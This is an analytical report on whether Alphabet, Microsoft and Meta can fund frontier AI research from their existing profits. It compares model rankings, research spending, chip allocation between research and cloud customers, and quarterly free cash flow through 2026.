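| Google | Cloud profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against an Alphabet-level loss of $5.8 billion the quarter before | Free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | Azure revenue up 48% | About $10 billion of AI sales to customers other than OpenAI in fiscal 2026, against $115.9 billion spent on property and equipment |
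| Meta | More clicks and conversions in its own tests | About 98% of revenue from advertising, and very few direct AI sales |

The cash figures overstate the case that older profits fund AI, because they compare one year's sales with spending on machines that will last several years. At Microsoft, depreciation and similar charges rose from $21.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $38.5 billion in fiscal 2026. AI sales of about $34 billion, including OpenAI's payments, would cover that increase and leave about $16 billion for electricity, staff and research. But much of the newest equipment has barely begun to depreciate, so sales will have to keep growing to cover the later charges.

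Google has the strongest case that AI covers its own costs. Google Cloud's quarterly profit rose by about $7.5 billion in a year, more than the entire Alphabet-level loss in the second quarter. Even if only that increase is credited to AI, it would cover all the shared research. The case would be weaker if much of the growth came from Anthropic spending money it got from Google.

Older profits better explain how Meta funds its lab and how Microsoft funds its own models. Neither company has shown sales that come close to paying for a frontier lab. AI has brought Meta real gains in advertising, but the company could have earned most of them with specialized models.

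The companies could settle much of this question by publishing a few more numbers. Alphabet doesn't report what it earns from Gemini, or how much of Google Cloud's revenue and backlog comes from Anthropic. Microsoft doesn't report its profit on sales to OpenAI or the cost of its own models. Meta doesn't report what its lab costs or how much advertising revenue AI has added. None of the three reports the computing power it uses for research separately from what it uses to serve customers.

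Even complete accounts wouldn't fully settle whether customers have to adopt AI before research can raise profits, because Meta uses its own AI. It can put a better ranking model into Instagram as soon as the model is ready, and advertisers don't have to learn anything new or buy any AI. Google Cloud's profits depend much more on other organizations finding uses for AI, or on investors who believe they will.

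## Have these companies built stronger AI than labs that live on sales and investment?

Mostly they have not. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI led two widely used rankings of AI models. Google was close behind and had briefly led one of them in October. Meta was further back, and Microsoft had only recently begun to train large general models of its own.

### What the rankings show

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in late October, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and a general category covering knowledge and reasoning.

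Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Within a week, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. A year earlier, Google held the record with Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch scores at 154. The record rose 20 points in a year, and at that rate a 5-point lead equals about three months of progress.

Smaller leads may not reflect a real difference between models. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, which put Anthropic at the top for the first time since 2024, according to ProPakistani. But the uncertainty in a single score is much larger than one point. Epoch AI gives a range of 152 to 163 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model that scored 156.

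The order is similar on the other index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 (max) is first with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, five points more than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third the next day with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

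### Google's year

Google's rank has depended heavily on which lab had most recently released a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were almost level in January 2026. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* gives them 50, 49 and 48 points on the version of the Artificial Analysis benchmark then in use. Google took first place in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

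Google then fell back. Fortune (2026) reports that it released four of its cheaper, faster Flash models in 106 days, but Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship that Pichai had promised for June, hadn't appeared by early September. Google's best model ranked tenth. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's lab, wrote "Gemini who?" after one of Meta's models passed all of Google's.

By the end of that month Google had caught up with OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the new model 53 points, level with OpenAI's best at the time and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place four weeks later, although only selected users could try it. Anthropic and OpenAI both overtook it within three weeks. Alphabet was very profitable throughout, so its profits don't explain the slump or the recovery.

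Google is still behind, but only slightly. Neon would have led the index at the beginning of November. It also costs users about a quarter as much per task as Fable 5.2 ($6.44 against $26.54), and it leads on some other tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* that Neon scored 87.4% on LiveBench 2.0, which mostly tests AI agents on practical work, while the best Anthropic and OpenAI models scored 84.9%.

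### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Meta was much further behind. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which developers couldn't download. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as expected, and it tightened the rules. When LMArena ranked the version Meta had released, it came 32nd.

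Anonymous posts also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions, which Meta denied. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different versions of the model for different benchmarks. He added that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. Zuckerberg responded with the hiring campaign that produced Meta Superintelligence Labs.

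Seventeen months after Llama 4, Meta had a model near the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on September 2, 2026, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Days later Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests, so scores from the old and new versions are not comparable. On the new version, the same model scored 48 and ranked fifth. In October Meta released Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, according to Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

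Meta did much worse in version 5 of the index, which came out two weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google's Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can't have scored more than 50. Meta's model still had the best result on one of the nine benchmarks, a test of questions about long professional documents. The standard version, Muse Wonder, scores 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), two points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI.

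Meta's spending seems to have helped it recover quickly, but the company hasn't secured a stable place among the leaders. The change of tests suggests that its models are weaker at some of the hard coding and science problems added in version 5.

### Microsoft's unfinished model

Microsoft's progress is harder to rank because the strongest evidence of it is about a base model, while both indexes test finished models. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that makes it a useful assistant.

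In October 2026 Suleyman told staff that the new MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类* (2026). *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a month later he made a more modest claim in public, calling the two models "in the same ballpark" on a test from OpenAI. The test measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. Microsoft's model scored 0.819, GPT-4 had scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8.

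If those figures are right, Microsoft has come close to a base model that OpenAI was already using in the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol itself was six points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index in September. A base model that predicts text well also needs further training to do much of what the index measures, such as working through a long coding task. In November Microsoft released more models, which Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promotes on value for money as well as quality.

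### Spending beside rank

The table sets scores on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index beside profits and the nearest available figure for research spending.

| | Best score, November 2026 | Operating profit of the whole company | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | Loss (2025) | More than $10 billion on training and running models, from its founding to early 2026 |
| OpenAI | 62 | Loss (2025) | $6.7 billion of research and development in the first half of 2025 |
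| Google | 61 | $129.0 billion (Alphabet, 2025) | $16.8 billion Alphabet-level loss, mostly AI research (2025) |
| Meta | 44, or at most 50 for Muse Wonder Full | $83.3 billion (2025) | Unknown part of $57.4 billion of research and development (2025) |
| Microsoft | None for MAI-Base-2 | $155.2 billion (fiscal 2026) | Unknown part of $35.6 billion of research and development (fiscal 2026) |

The companies' ranking doesn't follow their profits. The top two were losing money in 2025, and the most profitable company has the weakest results.

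Anthropic's figure comes from a March 2026 court filing by its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, and OpenAI's comes from *The Information*. The columns don't measure the same thing, so they can't show which lab gets the most from each dollar. But some of the differences are too large for accounting alone to explain. Meta lost $19.2 billion on Reality Labs in 2025, which is probably more than Anthropic had ever spent on computing.

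By 2026 the leading independent labs were also spending heavily, so OpenAI was not competing with Google on a small budget. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI from July 2025 to June 2026, while the Alphabet-level loss over the same twelve months was $21.6 billion. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also covered customers' use of its models and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI bought computing power elsewhere too. Google probably gets more computing power for each dollar because it has its own chips.

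### Why hasn't money bought the lead?

Building stronger AI depends partly on talent, which money does not reliably attract or keep. In 2017, eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and by 2023 all eight had left the company. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought one of them, Noam Shazeer, back from his startup. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way. These moves may be a cause of Anthropic's strength or a result of it, but in either case Google's larger profits did not keep the engineers from leaving.

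The independent labs have also worked on fewer things. Anthropic has concentrated on text and code, which the Artificial Analysis index mostly tests. Google DeepMind also works on video, robots, weather forecasting and biology. Its founder Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, which adds nothing to Gemini's score. Some of the spending that seems to have failed to produce a lead therefore went to other research.

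Large companies also need their chips for work other than research, but this only partly explains their results in AI. Epoch AI has estimated that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than any other company, but Search, YouTube and cloud customers all need a share of it. Microsoft's researchers have to wait for processors until the company's products have enough. However, OpenAI and Anthropic must also divide their machines between research and customers, and Meta, which had no cloud customers to serve, did worse than Google.

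Late starts matter most for Microsoft. Its contract with OpenAI limited the models it could train until October 2025, so it has had little more than a year to compete freely. Meta's current lab started only a few months before that date, though Meta had been building language models for much longer. Google did not start late, since both of its original labs are older than OpenAI. A late start also doesn't rule out success, since Moonshot was founded in 2023 and outscored Muse Wonder with far less money than Meta has.

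The last explanation is that incumbents have less to fear from falling behind. A programmer who pays for Claude can switch to GPT-6.2 in minutes, and Anthropic has no other business to absorb the loss. When Google went months without a new flagship model, advertisers kept paying. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this protection a "soft budget constraint". He argued that socialist state firms gave too little attention to costs and customers because they expected the government to cover their losses. DeepMind, which had £1.1 billion of loans canceled, certainly had a soft budget. But it used that freedom to produce AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and Google moved quickly once ChatGPT seemed to threaten Search.

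Labs may also learn from their customers. If Narayanan is right that developers learn from real use, millions of paying programmers give Anthropic and OpenAI evidence of where their agents fail. Google's long weakness in coding agents is consistent with this, and so is its recent improvement, if its own coding tool has given it more such evidence. None of the labs has published enough to test this explanation.

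No single explanation fits all three companies. Microsoft's contract and late start probably explain most of its gap. At Meta, the Llama 4 affair suggests problems with people and management that a larger budget could not fix immediately. Google's gap is so small, and has changed so often, that the timing of releases alone may explain it.

### Whose money built the leading labs?

A more serious flaw in the comparison is that OpenAI and Anthropic also had access to profits from advertising, cloud computing and office software, because companies with those businesses invested in them.

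OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, when OpenAI had very little revenue. By then Microsoft had committed about $3 billion and supplied the computers, so Windows and Office customers had indirectly paid for much of the model that put OpenAI ahead.

Anthropic's early funding was similar. Google had invested more than $3 billion by early 2025, and Amazon, which earns most of its profit from cloud computing, had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. Together that is more than $11 billion, about as much as Anthropic said it had spent on training and running all its models up to early 2026. Anthropic had also raised billions from other investors by then and had sales of its own, so Google and Amazon didn't cover all of that spending. But without them, Anthropic would have had to find far more money elsewhere when it had few customers.

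The rankings therefore compare labs that the incumbents own with labs they partly funded. Google sets Google DeepMind's budget and priorities, but its stake in Anthropic gave it no voting rights.

Microsoft offers the closest thing to a direct comparison because it funded both kinds of lab. Its investment in OpenAI gave it access to leading models for years, while its own division was still catching up in late 2026. The contract with OpenAI makes this an unfair test of Microsoft's researchers, but the case shows that profits from older businesses can fund frontier AI, though here mainly at a company Microsoft didn't control.

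## Can their research advance faster than customers take up AI?

Between 2014 and 2022, when frontier research was cheap, Google's research was years ahead of anything the company could sell. Nobody knows whether Google, Meta or Microsoft could repeat this at today's costs. Customers now want more computing power than these companies can supply, so none of them has had to pay for frontier research through a slump in AI sales. The shortage also makes researchers and customers compete for the same chips, so strong demand can slow research even at a rich company.

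### When there was almost nothing to sell

DeepMind spent its first years at Google mostly on games. In 2015 it published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score alone. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, four games to one, about a decade sooner than many experts had expected. DeepMind retired it from competition the following year. Professional players studied AlphaGo's games, but the market for a Go program was never large enough to fund a lab.

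AlphaFold shows that people can take up research quickly without paying for it. In a 2020 contest, its second version predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any competing method. DeepMind published the code in 2021 and gave the predictions away, and by July 2022 more than 500,000 researchers had used them. Alphabet founded a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, to develop drugs with the method, but a new drug usually takes around a decade to reach patients.

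Some of DeepMind's work did reach Google's products. In 2016 DeepMind published WaveNet, a method for generating speech that at first needed about 50 seconds to produce one second of sound. DeepMind made it a thousand times faster, and within about a year Google was using it in its free voice assistant.

All of this was cheap by present standards. DeepMind spent about £743 million in 2019, calculated by adding its revenue and loss. That was roughly $950 million, less than 3% of Alphabet's operating profit that year. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure exceeded that amount every two days. Alphabet's closest figure for central AI research is its Alphabet-level loss, which was $21.6 billion in the year to June 2026, about 23 times what DeepMind spent in 2019. That loss also includes the former Google Brain and some costs unrelated to AI, so research spending has grown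 less than 23-fold, though still greatly.

The training runs themselves cost very little, far less than staff and failed experiments. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2021 that AlphaFold had trained for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, or 64 chips. At about $2 per chip per hour, roughly what Google then charged customers, that comes to about $34,000.

Google's chatbot LaMDA is a closer parallel to today's models. Google announced it in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Romal Thoppilan and colleagues at Google wrote in 2022 that the largest version had 137 billion parameters and took 57.7 days to train on 1,024 TPUs. At the same rental price, the run would have cost about $2.8 million, roughly the profit Google Services earned every quarter of an hour in 2021.

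*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly refused to release the LaMDA chatbot to the public because they thought it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of LaMDA's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. In August 2022 Google let a small number of people try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations. After ChatGPT appeared, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff that a wrong answer could damage the company's reputation more than a startup's.

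Lack of demand doesn't explain the delay, since ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in about two months. Google could leave LaMDA in the lab because it had income from search advertising, whereas a startup with the same model would have needed to sell it. Outsiders saw little of what Google had built until another company released something similar, which is close to what worries Cotra.

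Google probably also made less progress because it waited. In March 2023 it released Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA, and many reviewers found it weaker than ChatGPT. Bard's weakness fits Narayanan's view that developers learn from real use, but it may also have come from the smaller model, which Google chose to save computing power.

In October 2026, Google again restricted a leading model, but only briefly. It gave selected users Gemini 4 Carbon, then released the slightly stronger Gemini 4 Neon to the public three weeks later. By comparison, the public waited 22 months between the announcement of LaMDA and the opening of Bard.

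### More users or heavier use?

Uptake in late 2026 looks slow or extremely fast, depending on the measure. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The Bureau's figure was below 4% in September 2023, but part of the rise comes from a change to the survey. In late 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods and services. The survey also counts every business equally, whether it is a corner shop or a large bank.

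*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, about the same as before.

At Google, by contrast, revenue from products built on its generative AI models grew nearly 400% in a year, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) put that growth at nearly 800% a quarter later. Such growth is easier from a small base, but customers' use of the models has also risen quickly.

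| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 45% (third quarter of 2025) | 53% (third quarter of 2026) |
| US employees who use AI at work daily (Gallup) | 10% (third quarter of 2025) | 16% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Tokens per minute that customers' software sends through Google's models (Alphabet) | 7 billion (third quarter of 2025) | 22 billion (second quarter of 2026) |

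Both sets of figures can be right because a few customers use a great deal of AI. In the year to April 2026, 330 Google Cloud customers each used more than a trillion tokens, and 35 of them more than ten trillion. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, ten trillion would cost $10 million. People and firms also start using new models heavily at once. 龙 reports in *谷歌CEO最新访谈* that they used 25 trillion tokens on Gemini 4 Argon in its first 72 hours, three times as many as on Gemini 3 over the same period.

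Google's research has so far advanced faster than broad adoption of AI, but not faster than sales. The record on Epoch AI's index rose by 20 points in the year to November 2026, while the share of companies that saw any effect on profit hardly moved. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a gap like this in their forecast for the whole economy. But a lab can fund research with revenue from a few hundred heavy users, which has grown very fast.

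### What the shortage hides

In a chip shortage, even sales are a poor measure of demand. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in January 2026 that the company's Azure forecast was better read as an "allocated capacity guide". Azure's revenue depends on how many chips Microsoft gives it. If Microsoft gave it twice as many, revenue might rise sharply without any change in demand. If demand fell moderately, revenue might not fall at all, because other customers would be waiting for the chips.

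The shortage has lasted longer than Microsoft expected. Foley's *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* (2025) reports that Hood had predicted some relief during the fiscal year that began in July 2025, but said in October that the shortage would last until at least June 2026. A year later she said demand still exceeded supply, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

Google has also been short of computing power. In February 2026 Pichai expected the shortage to last all year, and in April he said Google Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. By October he thought a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He added that companies across the industry would have liked to plan for twice as much computing power.

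PPC Land reports Pichai's view that the supply of memory and of the silicon wafers used to make chips limits the whole industry in the short term, however much companies spend. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that Microsoft's capital expenditure in the September 2026 quarter was $45.2 billion, although it had forecast more than $50 billion. Hood explained that some outside suppliers would deliver computing power later than planned. While chips are this scarce, profits from advertising or office software help a company secure its share of them, but they can't make research grow much faster than the chip supply.

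The claim that incumbents can do research without AI customers therefore remains untested at today's scale. To test it, AI sales would have to fall, or at least disappoint badly, while the company kept ordering chips for its researchers. Meta's advertising profit fell in 2022, but frontier research then cost a small fraction of what it does now.

Even a slump in demand would take time to affect research. Hood said that Microsoft's largest customers had already contracted for many of its graphics processors for the chips' entire useful life, so Microsoft would keep much of that revenue if new demand fell, as long as those customers could pay. Computing capacity also takes a long time to plan. Pichai says that Google's present computing power results from decisions he made in 2024. During the first year of a slump, researchers might get more chips, as they do in Amodei's example, because customers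 would leave some idle. Research would suffer two or three years later if the company had responded to the slump by ordering fewer chips.

Pichai doubts that the chips will sit idle for long. He concedes that bottlenecks or an economic shock could leave the industry with too much capacity for a while. But he points out that much of the optical fiber that telephone companies laid during the internet boom went unused, whereas Google runs short of computing power every day. That shortage is good evidence of demand in 2026, but weaker evidence of demand in 2029, when machines that Google is planning now will come into use.

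### A chip for researchers is a chip not rented out

The revenue a company gives up by keeping chips for research depends on how much customers want them. Suppose a company owns a million AI chips, and each costs $8,000 a year to own and run. Its products use 400,000 and its researchers use 200,000, which leaves 400,000 for cloud customers.

| | Weak demand | Strong demand | Strong demand and higher rents |
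|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that customers want | 300,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Chips available to customers | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Rent per chip per year | $16,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 |
| Research computing cost in the accounts | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| **Revenue forgone by keeping 200,000 chips for research** | $0 | $3.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

When demand is weak, the company gives up nothing by letting researchers use the chips, because another 100,000 are idle. When demand is strong, it turns away $3.2 billion, or $4.8 billion if the shortage pushes up rents. If managers expect the research on those chips to be worth $4 billion, they should go ahead in the first two cases but rent the chips out in the third. Customers' demand changes the decision, even though the research is equally promising in all three cases and the company is richest in the third.

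Google and Microsoft both say that research comes before cloud customers, though Microsoft puts its own products ahead of both. Pichai said in April 2026 that Google plans first for what DeepMind needs to train frontier models, and then for Search, YouTube and the cloud. In October he called having enough computing power for frontier research non-negotiable and said that the cloud business was "forgoing short-term revenues" to support it.

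In January 2026 Hood said that Azure's growth "would have been over 40" percent if it had received all the graphics processors that came online in the second half of 2025. Its actual growth was 39 percent. Fortune (2026) wrote that growth would have been "well above" 39 percent, a stronger claim than Hood's.

Foley gives Azure's revenue as more than $75 billion in fiscal 2025, or about $19 billion a quarter, so each extra percentage point of growth would be worth about $190 million a quarter. Microsoft gave up nearly $400 million in revenue in the quarter if "over 40" meant 41%, and about $1.1 billion if it meant 45%. Even the larger amount is less than 3% of Microsoft's average quarterly operating profit in fiscal 2026. Some of those chips went to Copilot, so research accounts for only part of the loss. But chips that arrived late in the period had little time to bring in revenue, and would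 have brought in more in later quarters.

Google's loss is harder to estimate. Pichai gave no figure for the revenue Google gave up or for the share of chips that researchers use. But Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said in February that "just over half" of Google's machine-learning computing power in 2026 would go to the cloud business. Research must therefore get less than half, and probably much less, because Search, YouTube, advertising, the Gemini app and Waymo also use the remainder.

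Microsoft discloses even less. Hood said in October 2025 that roughly half of a quarter's $34.9 billion in capital expenditure went on processors, but that share covered Azure, Microsoft's own products, research and the replacement of old equipment.

OpenAI may have devoted a larger share of its computing power to research than Google can. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and the rest on serving users. OpenAI has gained many more customers since, so research's share may have fallen.

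There are reasons to be cautious about the executives' accounts of their priorities. Hood was answering an analyst who had asked why Azure was growing more slowly than investors hoped, and giving chips to researchers is a more comfortable explanation than weak demand. Pichai was responding to suggestions that Google had given up on the frontier. 龙 describes a popular argument among investors that smaller models are good enough for most businesses, so Google should rent its TPUs to others at high prices and become the next Nvidia.

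Google Cloud's customers are also getting a great many chips, even if research has first claim on them. The division's revenue growth rose from 48% at the end of 2025 to 63% in the next quarter and then to 82%, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*. It reached 103% in the third quarter of 2026. Google also leased extra computing power for short periods to help some customers.

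Contracts will make it harder for Google to favor its researchers over cloud customers. In April 2026 it expected to turn just over half of its $462 billion cloud backlog into revenue within two years. That averages about $29 billion a quarter, compared with Google Cloud's total quarterly revenue of $20 billion at the time. Some of the backlog is for TPUs that Google will deliver to customers' own buildings, where its researchers can't use them. Once Google has signed such a contract, it can't easily take the chips back for a promising training run.

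Microsoft offers a small example of computing capacity going to customers rather than research. In the September 2026 quarter, its engineers found ways to get more work from existing processors and memory. According to 凤凰网, Microsoft used the freed capacity for Foundry, the service through which customers build on AI models. It also earned more per token from the best models than it had expected, which made serving customers more attractive, as in the last column of the table.

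Greater efficiency can ease the competition for chips. Google cut the unit cost of running Gemini by 78% during 2025, so it could serve about four and a half times as many requests for the same money. But customers' direct use of its models tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and Google was also putting Gemini into Search and its other products. Pichai sees some benefit in scarcity because it pushes researchers to invent methods that need less memory or computing power, though he didn't say how much scarcity would be too much.

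### When the company is its own customer

A company that uses AI to help with its AI research can use more chips without needing outside customers. If agents can write training software, run experiments and check the results for errors, a lab can use more chips by giving its researchers more agents. Pichai said one reason to stay at the frontier is that when a company uses one model to develop the next, a mediocre model makes its successor worse. He also thinks a lab at the frontier sees new abilities earlier than others and can prepare for them.

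The evidence is strongest at Google. In 2025, Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores them with automatic tests, and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to assign jobs to Google's machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an important step in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These gains are modest, but Google measured them in its own systems, and they freed up chips whether or not customers bought AI.

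Google's other figures concern programming in general. Ashkenazi said in February 2026 that agents wrote about half of Google's code, which engineers then reviewed. 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发，2027年算力难以锁定* (2026) reports that four weeks after the release of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's engineers were submitting 30% more code and reversing about a third fewer of their changes. Pichai didn't compare them with engineers who lacked the model, and research may not have grown as much as code did. The drop in reversals does make it less likely that the extra code was careless.

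Google has also used such help on Gemini itself. According to 龙, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told DeepMind researchers that one of Argon's main innovations was to rely more on models to develop models. Pichai described a partly automated process in which agents work with researchers at each stage. He said this was still very far from AI that improves itself without people.

Meta and Microsoft have published weaker evidence. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and called the improvement slow but undeniable. He gave no measurements. Nadella estimated in April 2025 that software had written 20–30% of the code in some of Microsoft's projects. In January 2026 he told investors that "compute is also R&D" to defend giving researchers chips that Azure could have sold, but he didn't say how much agents had sped up the researchers'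 work.

Internal use matters most when outside demand is weak. In the example above, weak demand left 100,000 chips idle. If the company gave each of 5,000 researchers enough agents to keep 20 chips busy, it would use all of them. Its researchers might then make faster progress in a year when customers bought less than expected, and outsiders looking at its sales would not see that progress.

This would also weaken the argument that research has to wait for feedback from use. Google's thousands of engineers can test a coding agent all day on real work, and their corrections show where it fails. They can't test a model meant to help nurses or run a warehouse this way. Narayanan's speed limit could therefore hold in most of the economy while AI research moved faster, at least in programming and experiments done on a computer.

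But a company's own researchers don't pay it for chips, so the company itself has to cover the $800 million a year it costs to keep those 100,000 chips. Google's advertising business could easily cover that, whereas an independent lab would need investors willing to fund research that had no buyers yet. The cost would be much higher if the company kept buying new chips for its agents every year, because it would have to fund each purchase from older profits, savings or loans until the research produced something that people would buy.

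## How much AI spending can existing profits cover?

Existing businesses at all three companies still bring in enough cash to pay for AI research, but at Alphabet and Meta that cash no longer covers all the data centers, servers and chips as well. The table shows the change over five quarters, in billions of dollars.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
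| Alphabet: operating cash flow | 48.4 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Alphabet: capital expenditure | 24.0 | 27.9 | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 |
| **Alphabet: free cash flow** | 24.5 | 24.6 | 10.1 | −5.9 | −9.1 |
| Meta: operating cash flow | 30.0 | 36.2 | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Meta: capital expenditure | 19.4 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| **Meta: free cash flow** | 10.6 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft: operating cash flow | 45.1 | 35.8 | 46.7 | 55.4 | over 43 |
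| Microsoft: capital expenditure, cash paid | 19.4 | 29.9 | 30.9 | 35.8 | over 25 |
| Microsoft: capital expenditure with finance leases | 34.9 | 37.5 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 45.2 |
| **Microsoft: free cash flow** | 25.7 | 5.9 | 15.8 | 19.6 | about 18.6 |

The companies define capital expenditure differently. Alphabet counts the cash it pays for property and equipment. Meta also counts its repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that work like buying equipment on credit. Microsoft subtracts only cash payments for property and equipment when it calculates free cash flow, but the capital expenditure it announces to investors also includes the value of equipment it acquires through finance leases.

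In the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's total capital spending, which includes finance leases, exceeded its cash payments by $15.5 billion. If Microsoft had paid cash for everything it acquired, its free cash flow would have been about $10 billion instead of $25.7 billion. The gap has since narrowed. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reports that in the latest quarter cash payments grew faster than total capital spending, which rose 30%, partly because finance leases made up less of the total. The minimums in the table's last column are based on that 30% rate.

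In July 2026, Meta forecast total expenses of $165–169 billion for the year, including wages, electricity and depreciation. It separately forecast capital expenditure of $130–145 billion, and has since raised the lower end to $135 billion. Adding the two forecasts would count some servers twice, once when Meta buys them and again as they depreciate.

### Why the cash ran out

Alphabet's free cash flow fell mainly because capital expenditure rose by $27.4 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow also fell by $6.1 billion, even though operating profit rose 30%. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, attributes most of the gap between operating profit and operating cash flow to working capital, which includes unsold goods and bills that customers haven't yet paid. Working capital and similar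 items used up $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, after releasing $3.8 billion a year earlier.

Alphabet should get some of that cash back. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026, probably because Google was building TPU systems for customers. Without the $17.4 billion outflow, free cash flow would have been about $8.4 billion, so the quarter's figure overstates the problem. Over the twelve months to September, free cash flow was still positive at $19.7 billion, though down 73%.

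Alphabet's free cash flow is likely to fall in the fourth quarter of 2026. The company plans capital expenditure of $195–205 billion for the year, according to S&P Global (2026), and had spent $132 billion of that by the end of September. That leaves $63–73 billion for the last three months. If operating cash flow matched the $52.4 billion of the same quarter in 2025, free cash flow would be between minus $11 billion and minus $21 billion.

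Meta's operating cash flow has hardly changed since early 2026, while its capital expenditure has risen by about 75%. S&P Global (2026) attributes the low spending in the first quarter largely to the timing of purchases, not to a decision to build less. To reach its forecast for the year, Meta has to spend another $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than its operating cash flow in any quarter in the table. It expects record revenue of $73–76 billion that quarter, which should bring in more cash but probably not enough to cover the spending.

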